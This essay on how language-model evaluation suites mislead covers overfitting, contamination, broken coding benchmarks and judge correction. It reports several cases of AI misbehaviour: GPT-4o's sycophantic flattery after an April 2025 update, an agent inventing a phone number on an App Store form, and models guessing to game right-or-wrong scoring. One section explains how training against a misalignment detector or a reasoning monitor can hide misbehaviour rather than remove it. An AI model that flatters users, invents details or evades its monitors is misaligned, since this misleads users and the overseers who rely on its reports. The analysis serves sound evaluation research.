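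The clearest case of overfitting came from a choice of training data. IFEval tests whether a model can follow 25 types of precise instructions that a program can check. For the unseen version, IFEval-OOD, the team wrote 52 new types, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. They then trained versions of the smaller model without particular kinds of fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | MATH | DeepMind Math |
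|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The persona data are synthetic examples that the team generated for particular skills, including precise instruction-following. They raised the score on IFEval, the development test, by 19.2 points but did not improve the score on the new types of instruction. Anyone looking only at the development score would have called this the best decision in the whole mix. The mathematics data added 8.0 points to the development test and 9.0 to the unseen one. Only the unseen scores showed that the persona data had taught a narrow skill.

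Lambert and colleagues also conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval, because every model they tested scored far lower on the new types. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for example, fell from 80.6 to 26.1. I find this less convincing than the persona result. Some of the new instructions are very hard (one requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet), and a harder test would lower every score even without overfitting.

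The comparison with Meta's models also reversed on the unseen suite. On the twelve development tests, the smaller Tülu 3 averages 65.1 to Llama 3.1 Instruct's 62.9. On the seven unseen tests, Llama leads 36.4 to 34.2. The larger Tülu 3 leads by 2.1 points on the development tests and trails by 4.1 on the unseen ones. Lambert and colleagues point out that nobody outside Meta knows whether it used some of the unseen tests while developing Llama. If it did, the comparison is unfair to Tülu 3, which was developed without them.

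### Training on the test itself

Choosing between models leaks information about the test set gradually, but training on the test questions, which researchers call contamination, can leak all of it at once. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) did this on purpose, training very small models (23 million to 220 million parameters) on the test sets of HELM-lite, a public suite of ten tests.

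One model with 69 million parameters, trained on nine of the tests, beat the top model on the public ranking on all nine. On MMLU, for example, it scored 88.5%, compared with 80.9% for the top-ranked model. On the tenth, a science test called OpenBookQA, it scored 0%, compared with 97.2% for the best model. Guessing would have scored higher on this multiple-choice test, so the model probably wasn't producing usable answers at all.

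This was a deliberate worst case, and any unseen test would expose it. Accidental contamination is harder to notice because the model is otherwise competent. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions, and 10% of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it has memorised those, it will score 64%. That four-point gain is larger than the lead in many comparisons, and the model's other results would look normal.

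### Selecting with a detector and training against it

A test for dangerous behaviour loses its value in the same two ways, and the difference between choosing and training matters even more here. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, considers a developer with an imperfect test for whether a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The developer can reject models that fail the test or make passing it part of the training objective.

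Suppose half of all models from a training process are misaligned, and the detector catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 500 are misaligned and 100 of these pass. Of the 500 sound models, 450 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 100 in 550, or 18%, chance of being misaligned. If a model fails, the developer can discard it and train another from scratch. As long as each attempt is independent, the first model to pass still has an 18% chance of being misaligned, however many failed before it.

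Training against the detector changes its 80% catch rate. Training can lower the detector's score by correcting a model's misalignment or by making it harder to detect, and the score doesn't show which has happened. If the detector ends up catching only 10% of misaligned models, 450 of the 500 misaligned models will pass, along with the 450 sound ones. A passing model then has a 50% chance of being misaligned, the same as before the test.

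Training might also reduce the share of misaligned models, so whether it beats selection depends on the size of each effect. If training lowers that share from 50% to 30% but also lowers the detection rate to 20%, a passing model has a 28% chance of being misaligned, compared with 18% under selection. If training lowers the share to 10%, the developer does better than with selection, even if the detector has become useless. But the developer would need a second detector, not used in training, to tell these cases apart.

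Selection isn't completely safe either. Developers usually change the recipe after a failure, and some changes will make misalignment harder to detect, so repeated selection can become a slow form of training against the detector. Suppose there are ten recipes, all equally likely to produce a misaligned model. The detector catches 80% of the misaligned models from nine of them, but only 10% from the tenth. If the developer picks recipes at random, a passing model has a 23% chance of being misaligned. If the developer then repeats the process, each time favouring recipes in proportion to how often they passed, the chance rises to 48% by the tenth round.

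The 18% also depends on two figures that nobody knows well, the share of models that are misaligned to begin with and the detection rate. If 99% of models are misaligned to begin with, a passing model still has a 96% chance of being misaligned. Repeated failures can warn of this, because with the original figures, ten in a row would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening. A developer who sees ten should suspect the recipe instead of trying an eleventh time. The detection rate is uncertain because developers may have to measure it on models they made misaligned on purpose. If the detector catches only 40% of the models that become misaligned by accident, the 18% rises to 40%.

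Experiments have found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can produce a model that still misbehaves but shows fewer signs of it. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that it keeps the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, from its automated graders. A grader without access to the reasoning can't directly reward a model for making it look harmless, so the reasoning remains more useful as evidence. Training on the answers can still change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

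## How well the suite tracks real outcomes

A team can write new questions, keep them out of training, ask enough of them to get narrow error bars, and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose it wants a model that helps hospital doctors, and tests candidates on medical exam questions. An exam question usually contains every fact needed to answer it, whereas a doctor often has to notice that a fact is missing. The exam score may be accurate and still be poor evidence of how useful the model would be on a ward. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to represent.

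Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for qualities such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to language models by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Any of the three can fit the others poorly. AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is little evidence that a model can do harder arithmetic. Strict rules about answer format can make scores understate a model's ability, because it can solve a problem and still lose the mark.

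To check validity, a team can ask experts whether the questions cover all the important parts of a skill, or see whether the scores agree more with other tests of that skill than with tests of different skills. For choosing a model, the most useful check is whether the scores predict how well models later perform in use.

Few benchmarks come with that last kind of evidence. Bean's team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024. They used keywords, an automatic screen and manual checks to narrow these to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts reviewed those papers.

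| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even where a paper gave a definition, the reviewers considered it contested in 47.8% of cases, "harmlessness" being a typical example. The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the reviewers' agreement on 46 papers that two people reviewed was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't prove it, but a team that adds a published test to its suite has to check for itself whether the test measures what its name suggests.

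In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) also found significant risk in all 26 popular benchmarks they assessed. They based the assessment on a list of 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision. But their method assumes that each failure will happen unless the benchmark's public documents describe a safeguard, so some of that risk may only reflect gaps in the documentation.

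### Coding tests that reject correct code

Coding should be an easy case, because a program either works or it doesn't. The best-known coding benchmark of recent years is SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change. It passes if the change satisfies hidden tests of the fix and doesn't break anything else. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

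Those precautions weren't enough, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited the 138 problems its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found that at least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description didn't mention, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

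The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked as most likely to be faulty. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 if all the others are sound, which is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated with some confidence. If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. With so little room left, further gains could come from guessing what a test checked for, or from having seen the original fix in training.

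OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks it missed. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

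Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound ones would score at most 70%, but one model scored 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. This was the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. Lenient tests give some models credit for incomplete work, while other faults deny some models credit for correct work. These errors may roughly cancel in an average score, but they can still put two models in the wrong order.

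### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a faultless test suite measures only whether code behaves as the tests require. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has compared these two standards twice.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged none fit to merge as it stood, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems,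 and one didn't do the job properly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of the four, a third of the time the whole task would take, so the agent's work had some value even though it wasn't ready to use.

Four submissions is a small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and would have merged only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

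After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because it uses a rate of 68% measured on only 47 fixes, which has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but its averages imply that the gap would still be about 16 points if the true rate were 55%.

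The gap was smaller than in the 2025 study partly because the work was easier. The human fixes in the 2026 study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. METR also told the maintainers not to mark a change down for lacking tests.

METR's results suggest that the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers varies between models, so test results may mislead a team trying to choose the best one. Claude 4 Opus passed more of the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because many of those that now worked fell short on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Test results alone would have shown clear progress in the first case and missed a real difference in the second. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than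 test scores, but it treats this as weak evidence. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two organisations counted different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, on problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR counted correct solutions that the tests did reject. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

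The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the complaints, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The tests in the coding studies measure part of what people want. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, its release process had no test for sycophancy at all. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week,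 according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post OpenAI published around the time of the rollback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects.

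Before the launch, the offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company followed the evaluation and A/B results rather than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

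The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with usage and side-by-side preferences, and the update had trained the model partly on those same ratings. A good result was therefore to be expected whether or not the model had become more helpful. Even a test with real users in the real product is trustworthy only if it measures something that the training didn't optimise and runs long enough for the harm to appear. OpenAI's first post said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

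The testers turned out to be right, but that doesn't mean a vague complaint should always stop a launch, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A less disruptive response would have been to treat the complaint as a sign of a possible gap in the evaluations, delay the launch for a few days, and write some prompts that would reveal sycophancy.

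OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Previously, the evaluations that could block a launch had dealt mostly with malicious users. In a primary evaluation suite, the equivalent change would be to make good behaviour a minimum requirement instead of one consideration among several.

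### Correcting a cheap judge with a trusted sample

Teams often can't afford the trusted measurement on every item. METR's maintainers could review a few hundred changes, whereas an automatic judge can score many thousands. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines the two. The cheap judge scores every item, people score a random sample of the same items, and the sample shows how far the judge is off on average:

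corrected score = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge score) on the audited items

Suppose a language model judges 10,000 answers and passes 72% of them. People then check 300 of the 10,000, chosen at random. They pass 66% of this sample, while the judge passes 74% of it. The judge's pass rate is therefore 8 points too high, and the corrected score is 72 + (66 − 74) = 64%. This is lower than the people's 66% because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly better than the rest.

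The correction works however bad the judge is, since a bad judge only makes the result less precise. For yes-or-no scores, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance equivalent to

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

where p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of items it scores, m is the number that people audit, d is the share of items on which people and judge disagree, and b is the judge's average error. (The formula treats the n and m items as separate samples, but in this example the overlap makes almost no difference.)

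Suppose the judge wrongly passed 33 of the 300 audited answers and wrongly failed 9, so that d is 14% and b is 8%. The standard error is then 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 68%. The 300 human scores alone would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and people would have to check about 480 answers to reach 2.2. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit. Having the judge score a million answers instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only to 2.1 points, but auditing 1,200 answers instead of 300 would reduce it to 1.1.

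With a poor enough judge, the basic method can do worse than human scores alone. If people and judge disagreed on 30% of the answers, for example, the standard error would be 3.2 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight λ:

corrected score = human average on the audited items + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the audited items)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, a weight of 1 gives the basic method, and the software picks the weight that gives the most precise result. In the example with 14% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives a score of 64.6% with a standard error of 2.0 points.

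The audited items have to be a random sample of the items the judge scored. Suppose the judge is too generous by 8 points on hard questions, which make up a quarter of the suite, and right on average elsewhere. Its overall error is then 2 points. If the team audits only hard questions, because those seem most worth checking, it will subtract 8 points instead of 2. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified didn't use a random sample either, so its 59.4% can't be used to correct for errors across the whole benchmark. The judge's scores must also be independent of the audit, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. A team that adjusts its judge until it agrees with the 300 human scores needs new human scores to measure the remaining error.

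Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that it is unsafe to skip the correction when the judge agrees well with people, as many researchers do. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A comparison between two models depends on whether the judge's errors are the same for both, and you can't tell that from an overall agreement figure. Suppose the judge scores model A at 72% and model B at 70%, but overrates A by 8 points, because A writes longer answers, and B by 3. The true scores are 64% and 67%, so B is better. With 10,000 answers from each model, the judge's 2-point lead for A would be more than three standard errors and would look decisive.

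A team should therefore audit answers from both candidates. Arawjo advises using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.2, and considers it worthwhile from 0.4. The squared correlation is 0.46 in the example with 300 audited answers. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human scores, but a comparison needs far more. Correcting the scores often leaves a team less certain than the raw scores did. With 300 audited answers from each model, the standard error of the corrected difference would be about 3 points if the audits were independent, so B's lead of 3 points could easily be chance.

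Prediction-powered inference also can't correct for faults in the human scores. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a judge perfectly corrected to match their ratings will also score flattery highly.

### Evaluation in real settings

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for supplementing benchmark suites with open-world evaluations, in which an agent gets a long, messy real-world task and people study in detail what it does. They point out that a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so benchmarks can overstate what models can do elsewhere. Benchmarks can also understate what models can do, because an agent may fail when it meets a CAPTCHA or runs out of budget. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested.

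As a first trial, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store, which meant signing the app, writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention by a person after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Larger projects cost more. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which its agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Experts also have to read the logs, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and may miss things even with automated help.

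Kapoor and colleagues largely agree with the usual objection that nobody can repeat such a test exactly or use it to compare models fairly. Websites change, evaluators intervene at different points, and one agent's results can vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. A single success shows that something is possible but not that the agent is reliable, since an agent that succeeds only one time in 20 will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. A team would need about 80 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60%. At $1,000 a run, that comes to $160,000 for one comparison on one task. Fixing the wasteful checks would make the runs much cheaper but wouldn't reduce the cost of the experts' time.

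Kapoor and colleagues reply that standardisation is part of what limits benchmarks, and that open-world evaluations are meant to complement them. A team choosing between two candidates should therefore still decide by the suite. Open-world runs are more useful for finding what the suite leaves out. In the App Store trial, for example, the agent made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A test that checked only whether the app was published would have counted the run as a complete success. Someone who read the log could add a test of whether agents invent personal details when a form requires them, and run it on every later candidate.

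## Letting evaluation gaps set development priorities

Teams often use evaluation results to decide what to train next. When a test shows that agents invent phone numbers, for example, the obvious next step is to train the model not to. Teams score the current model on their evaluation suite, compare each score with a target or a rival model's score, and list the shortfalls. They then collect data or build training tasks for the largest shortfalls, retrain the model and measure again. Teams that first used the suite to choose between finished candidates now also use it to decide which candidates to build.

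### Two examples of the practice

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the data from their previous project, Tülu 2, and looked for skills on which the resulting model lagged behind the best models. For each of these skills, they collected public datasets and generated new examples. They then trained specialist models, choosing the data for each based only on its results on one skill. A specialist's score is roughly the highest the team's data can produce on that skill. If the general model scores 30 on a test, a rival 60 and the specialist 40, a better balance of the existing data can close only about 10 points of the 30-point gap.

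The team merged the specialist mixes and kept adding and removing datasets to improve whatever still lagged. Compared with the old data, the final mix raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over twelve tests by about 12 points after supervised fine-tuning. MATH rose from 14.0 to 31.5, IFEval from 42.3 to 72.8, and safety from 70.7 to 93.1. Scores fell by 0.4 points on DROP and from 49.4 to 46.8 on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

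The Olmo 3 team used a similar cycle for midtraining, with two kinds of experiment. One kind, which they call a microanneal, tests a single source of data. Ettinger and colleagues mixed 5 billion tokens from the source with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a partly finished model on the mixture, and compared the result with the same amount of training on web text alone. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources, ran 80 microanneals and kept five sources.

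The team put sources that did well into an integration test, a full training run on a candidate mix of 100 billion tokens. They scored the resulting model on their main suite, then fine-tuned it and scored it again on a separate set of tests for finished assistants. They ran five rounds, and the paper reports three of them.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the main suite | 49.7 | 50.7 | 53.1 |
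| Mathematics | 47.4 | 48.7 | 57.1 |
| Code | 23.4 | 24.4 | 27.7 |
| Filling gaps in code | 28.4 | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| Short written answers | 68.3 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Average after fine-tuning (other tests) | 35.2 | 35.3 | 37.3 |

The improvement was slightly less consistent across the measures than Ettinger's team says, since the score for filling gaps in code fell by 2.5 points between rounds 3 and 5. The second set of tests was also worth running, because the main suite's average rose by a point between rounds 1 and 3, but almost none of that gain was left after fine-tuning. The team removed leaked test questions from the training data only in round 5, so the table probably understates the final gain.

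### The case for following the gaps

The main argument for this practice is that it finds real faults. A score of 14 on MATH was a weakness, and the mathematics data that Lambert's team added also improved results on the unseen mathematics test. The cycle can also be cheap. One fine-tuning run of the smaller Tülu 3 model took six hours on 32 GPUs, which would cost less than $400 at $2 per GPU-hour.

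A list of gaps also gives separate groups a common aim. On Olmo 3, people working on mathematics, code and question answering could each test their own data without waiting for the others, and the integration tests showed whether the pieces worked together. Wei argues that a key part of a team leader's job is to dictate which test to optimise. He sees good tests as the objective function for researchers, much as loss is for a model.

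Before collecting data to close a gap, a team should read some of the failed answers. When Ettinger's team added the special markers that separate turns in a chat to its midtraining data, the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.4 to 0. The model had started to write the markers in its answers, which mostly stopped the grading program from reading them. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0. A list of gaps would have put school mathematics at the top, but collecting more mathematics data would have been the wrong response.

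### The largest gap is partly luck

Suppose a model trails its rival by exactly 2 points on each of 12 tests, and each measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 12 such errors is, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above zero, so the largest gap will look like

2 + 2 × 1.63 ≈ 5.3 points

The same inflation affects the winner among several candidates. It does more harm here because the team measures again after doing the work. The second measurement has fresh errors, so the gap will shrink to about 2 points even if the new data did nothing, and the team will credit the data with a 3.3-point improvement.

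Noise can also lead the team to prioritise the wrong gap. If one of the 12 true gaps is 4 points and the others are 2, the 4-point gap will look the largest only about 31% of the time. Halving the error, which takes about four times as many questions, raises that to 64%.

Adding questions to an evaluation doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. When Lambert's team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model three times, changing only the random seed, its average test scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Five runs of the smaller model stayed within 0.3 points of one another. Two midtraining runs of the larger Olmo 3 model that differed only in their seed ended 1.3 points apart in mathematics. A 2-point gap found in one run of a large model may therefore be due to the seed.

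### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists have studied this risk in ordinary jobs. In the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out, an employee divides effort between tasks, and in the most important case the personal cost depends only on the total. With two tasks, the employer sees a noisy measure of the effort on each, t₁ and t₂, and pays a wage that rises by α₁ for each unit of the first measure and α₂ for each unit of the second. The employee dislikes risk, to a degree r. The best contract maximises

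B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½ × r × (α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

where B is the value of the work to the employer, C is its cost to the employee, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of independent measurement errors. The last term is what the uncertainty of the wage costs the employee. The employer can't choose t₁ and t₂ directly, because the employee picks whatever effort is best for them given α₁ and α₂.

If the employer has no way to measure the second task, α₂ must be zero. An employee who moves an hour from the second task to the first loses no pay and earns α₁, so even a tiny bonus for the first task moves all the effort there. If the employer needs both tasks, a fixed wage can be better, because the employee has no reason to favour either one and can follow instructions. This only works if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

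The model also has something to say about tasks that the employer can measure badly. Suppose the employer needs equal amounts of both tasks, an hour of balanced work is worth p, and the cost of T hours is cT²/2. The two bonuses must be equal, or the employee will drop one task. Calling the common bonus α, the employee works until cT = α, and the employer does best by setting

α = p / (1 + rc(σ₁² + σ₂²))

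With p and rc both equal to 1 and both variances at 0.25, the best bonus for both tasks is 0.67. If the variance on the second task rises to 3.75, the best bonus for both falls to 0.20. The employer still measures the first task just as accurately, but should reward it much less because the second is hard to measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers who are paid by their students' test scores and may therefore neglect curiosity and creative thinking. AI researchers rarely earn a bonus per benchmark point, but promotion, credit and computing time can have the same effect if they depend on measured gains. The strength of this effect in AI laboratories is unknown, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out people who care about a task for its own sake, as many safety researchers presumably do.

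The model's remedy is to group tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure. One person gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker incentives. On a team developing an AI model, the people working on, say, honesty in long conversations wouldn't also have to keep a coding score from falling.

### Practising the format of the test

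A team can easily end up closing a gap by teaching the model what a particular test looks like. For Tülu 3, Lambert's team started from 33 handwritten examples and generated about 30,000 more, covering exactly the types of instruction that IFEval checks. These persona data helped on IFEval but not on new types of instruction.

Targeted data aren't always this narrow. Ettinger's team tested a dataset that an earlier project had built to raise GSM8K scores, and it added 38.2 points on GSM8K and 10.4 on MATH. A dataset of rewritten mathematical web pages, aimed at neither test, added 27.4 and 18.5. The first dataset's gains were much more lopsided, which suggests that part of its GSM8K gain came from practice for that test. But a third dataset, with 100 new variations on each of the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set, added 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K, so imitating one test helped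 just as much with the other.

Format can even matter more than having seen the questions. The same team found that all of GSM8K had leaked into its midtraining data. Yet the model scored higher on the benchmark when the leaked copies were removed, apparently because their format didn't match the test's.

Preparation also distorts comparisons with rival models. A weaker model can outscore a stronger one because its training happened to include more data like the test, a problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues called "training on the test task" in 2024. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same preparation. They compared 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's training set before testing it on that benchmark.

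Without this preparation, the benchmarks often ranked models differently. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.52, which means that they put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With preparation, the average was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between the two mathematics tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in how well models had been prepared for each benchmark.

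A team can run the same check on a single gap if the rival's parameters are public. The team fine-tunes both models on a few thousand examples of the task and tests them again. If the gap disappears, the rival's training had probably just prepared it better for the task, and the team can close the gap with a small amount of data or choose to leave it.

The method has limits. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so some of the agreement must reflect differences in size that would show up on any test. Nearly all the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Most users use a model as released, so failing because it doesn't understand the format of a request is still a fault for them. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains the right way to judge whether a model is ready to use.

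### Marking that rewards guessing

Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that admits it doesn't know scores zero, the same as one that gives a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is then never the best response, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being marked right and so has an expected score above zero.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 of them right, while model B says it doesn't know. A scores 64 and B scores 60. If B's developers try to close the 4-point gap, the quickest way is to teach B to guess, which adds 36 wrong answers.

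Taking points off for errors changes the incentive. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention scores 0, a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − k(1 − p)

from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. With 3 points the threshold is 75%, and with 9 points it is 90%. At a penalty of just 1 point, A's score would be 28 and B's would still be 60. The test has to state the penalty in its instructions, since a model can't otherwise know how cautious to be.

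Right-or-wrong marking is common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench. Expressing uncertainty doesn't suit every test on the list, though. "I don't know" is a sensible reply to a science question, but not to an IFEval prompt that asks for exactly three paragraphs. The harm is clearest in fields like medicine. Kapoor and colleagues point out that always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

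There is also a remedy on the training side. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate and increase its wrong answers in other fields. They had models state a confidence q along with each answer, and added a Brier score, a standard penalty for misjudged confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

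where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². The model therefore does best by picking its most likely answer and being honest about how likely it is. With p at 30%, honesty earns 0.09 on average and claiming certainty earns −0.4. According to Damani's team, this improved both accuracy and confidence estimates. But a suite that records only right and wrong answers won't show the second improvement, so a team that follows the suite has no reason to adopt the method.

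### Borrowed priorities

The gaps a team finds in its model depend on which rival it chooses for comparison. The table shows how far the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trails three models of similar size on five of its tests. A negative number means Tülu 3 leads.

| Test | Gap to Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap to Llama 3.1 8B | Gap to Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 26.2 | −1.2 | −13.9 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 10.5 | 3.7 | −12.2 |
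| MMLU (knowledge) | 8.4 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | −5.5 | −10.3 | 9.2 |
| Safety | −10.5 | −10.3 | −10.0 |

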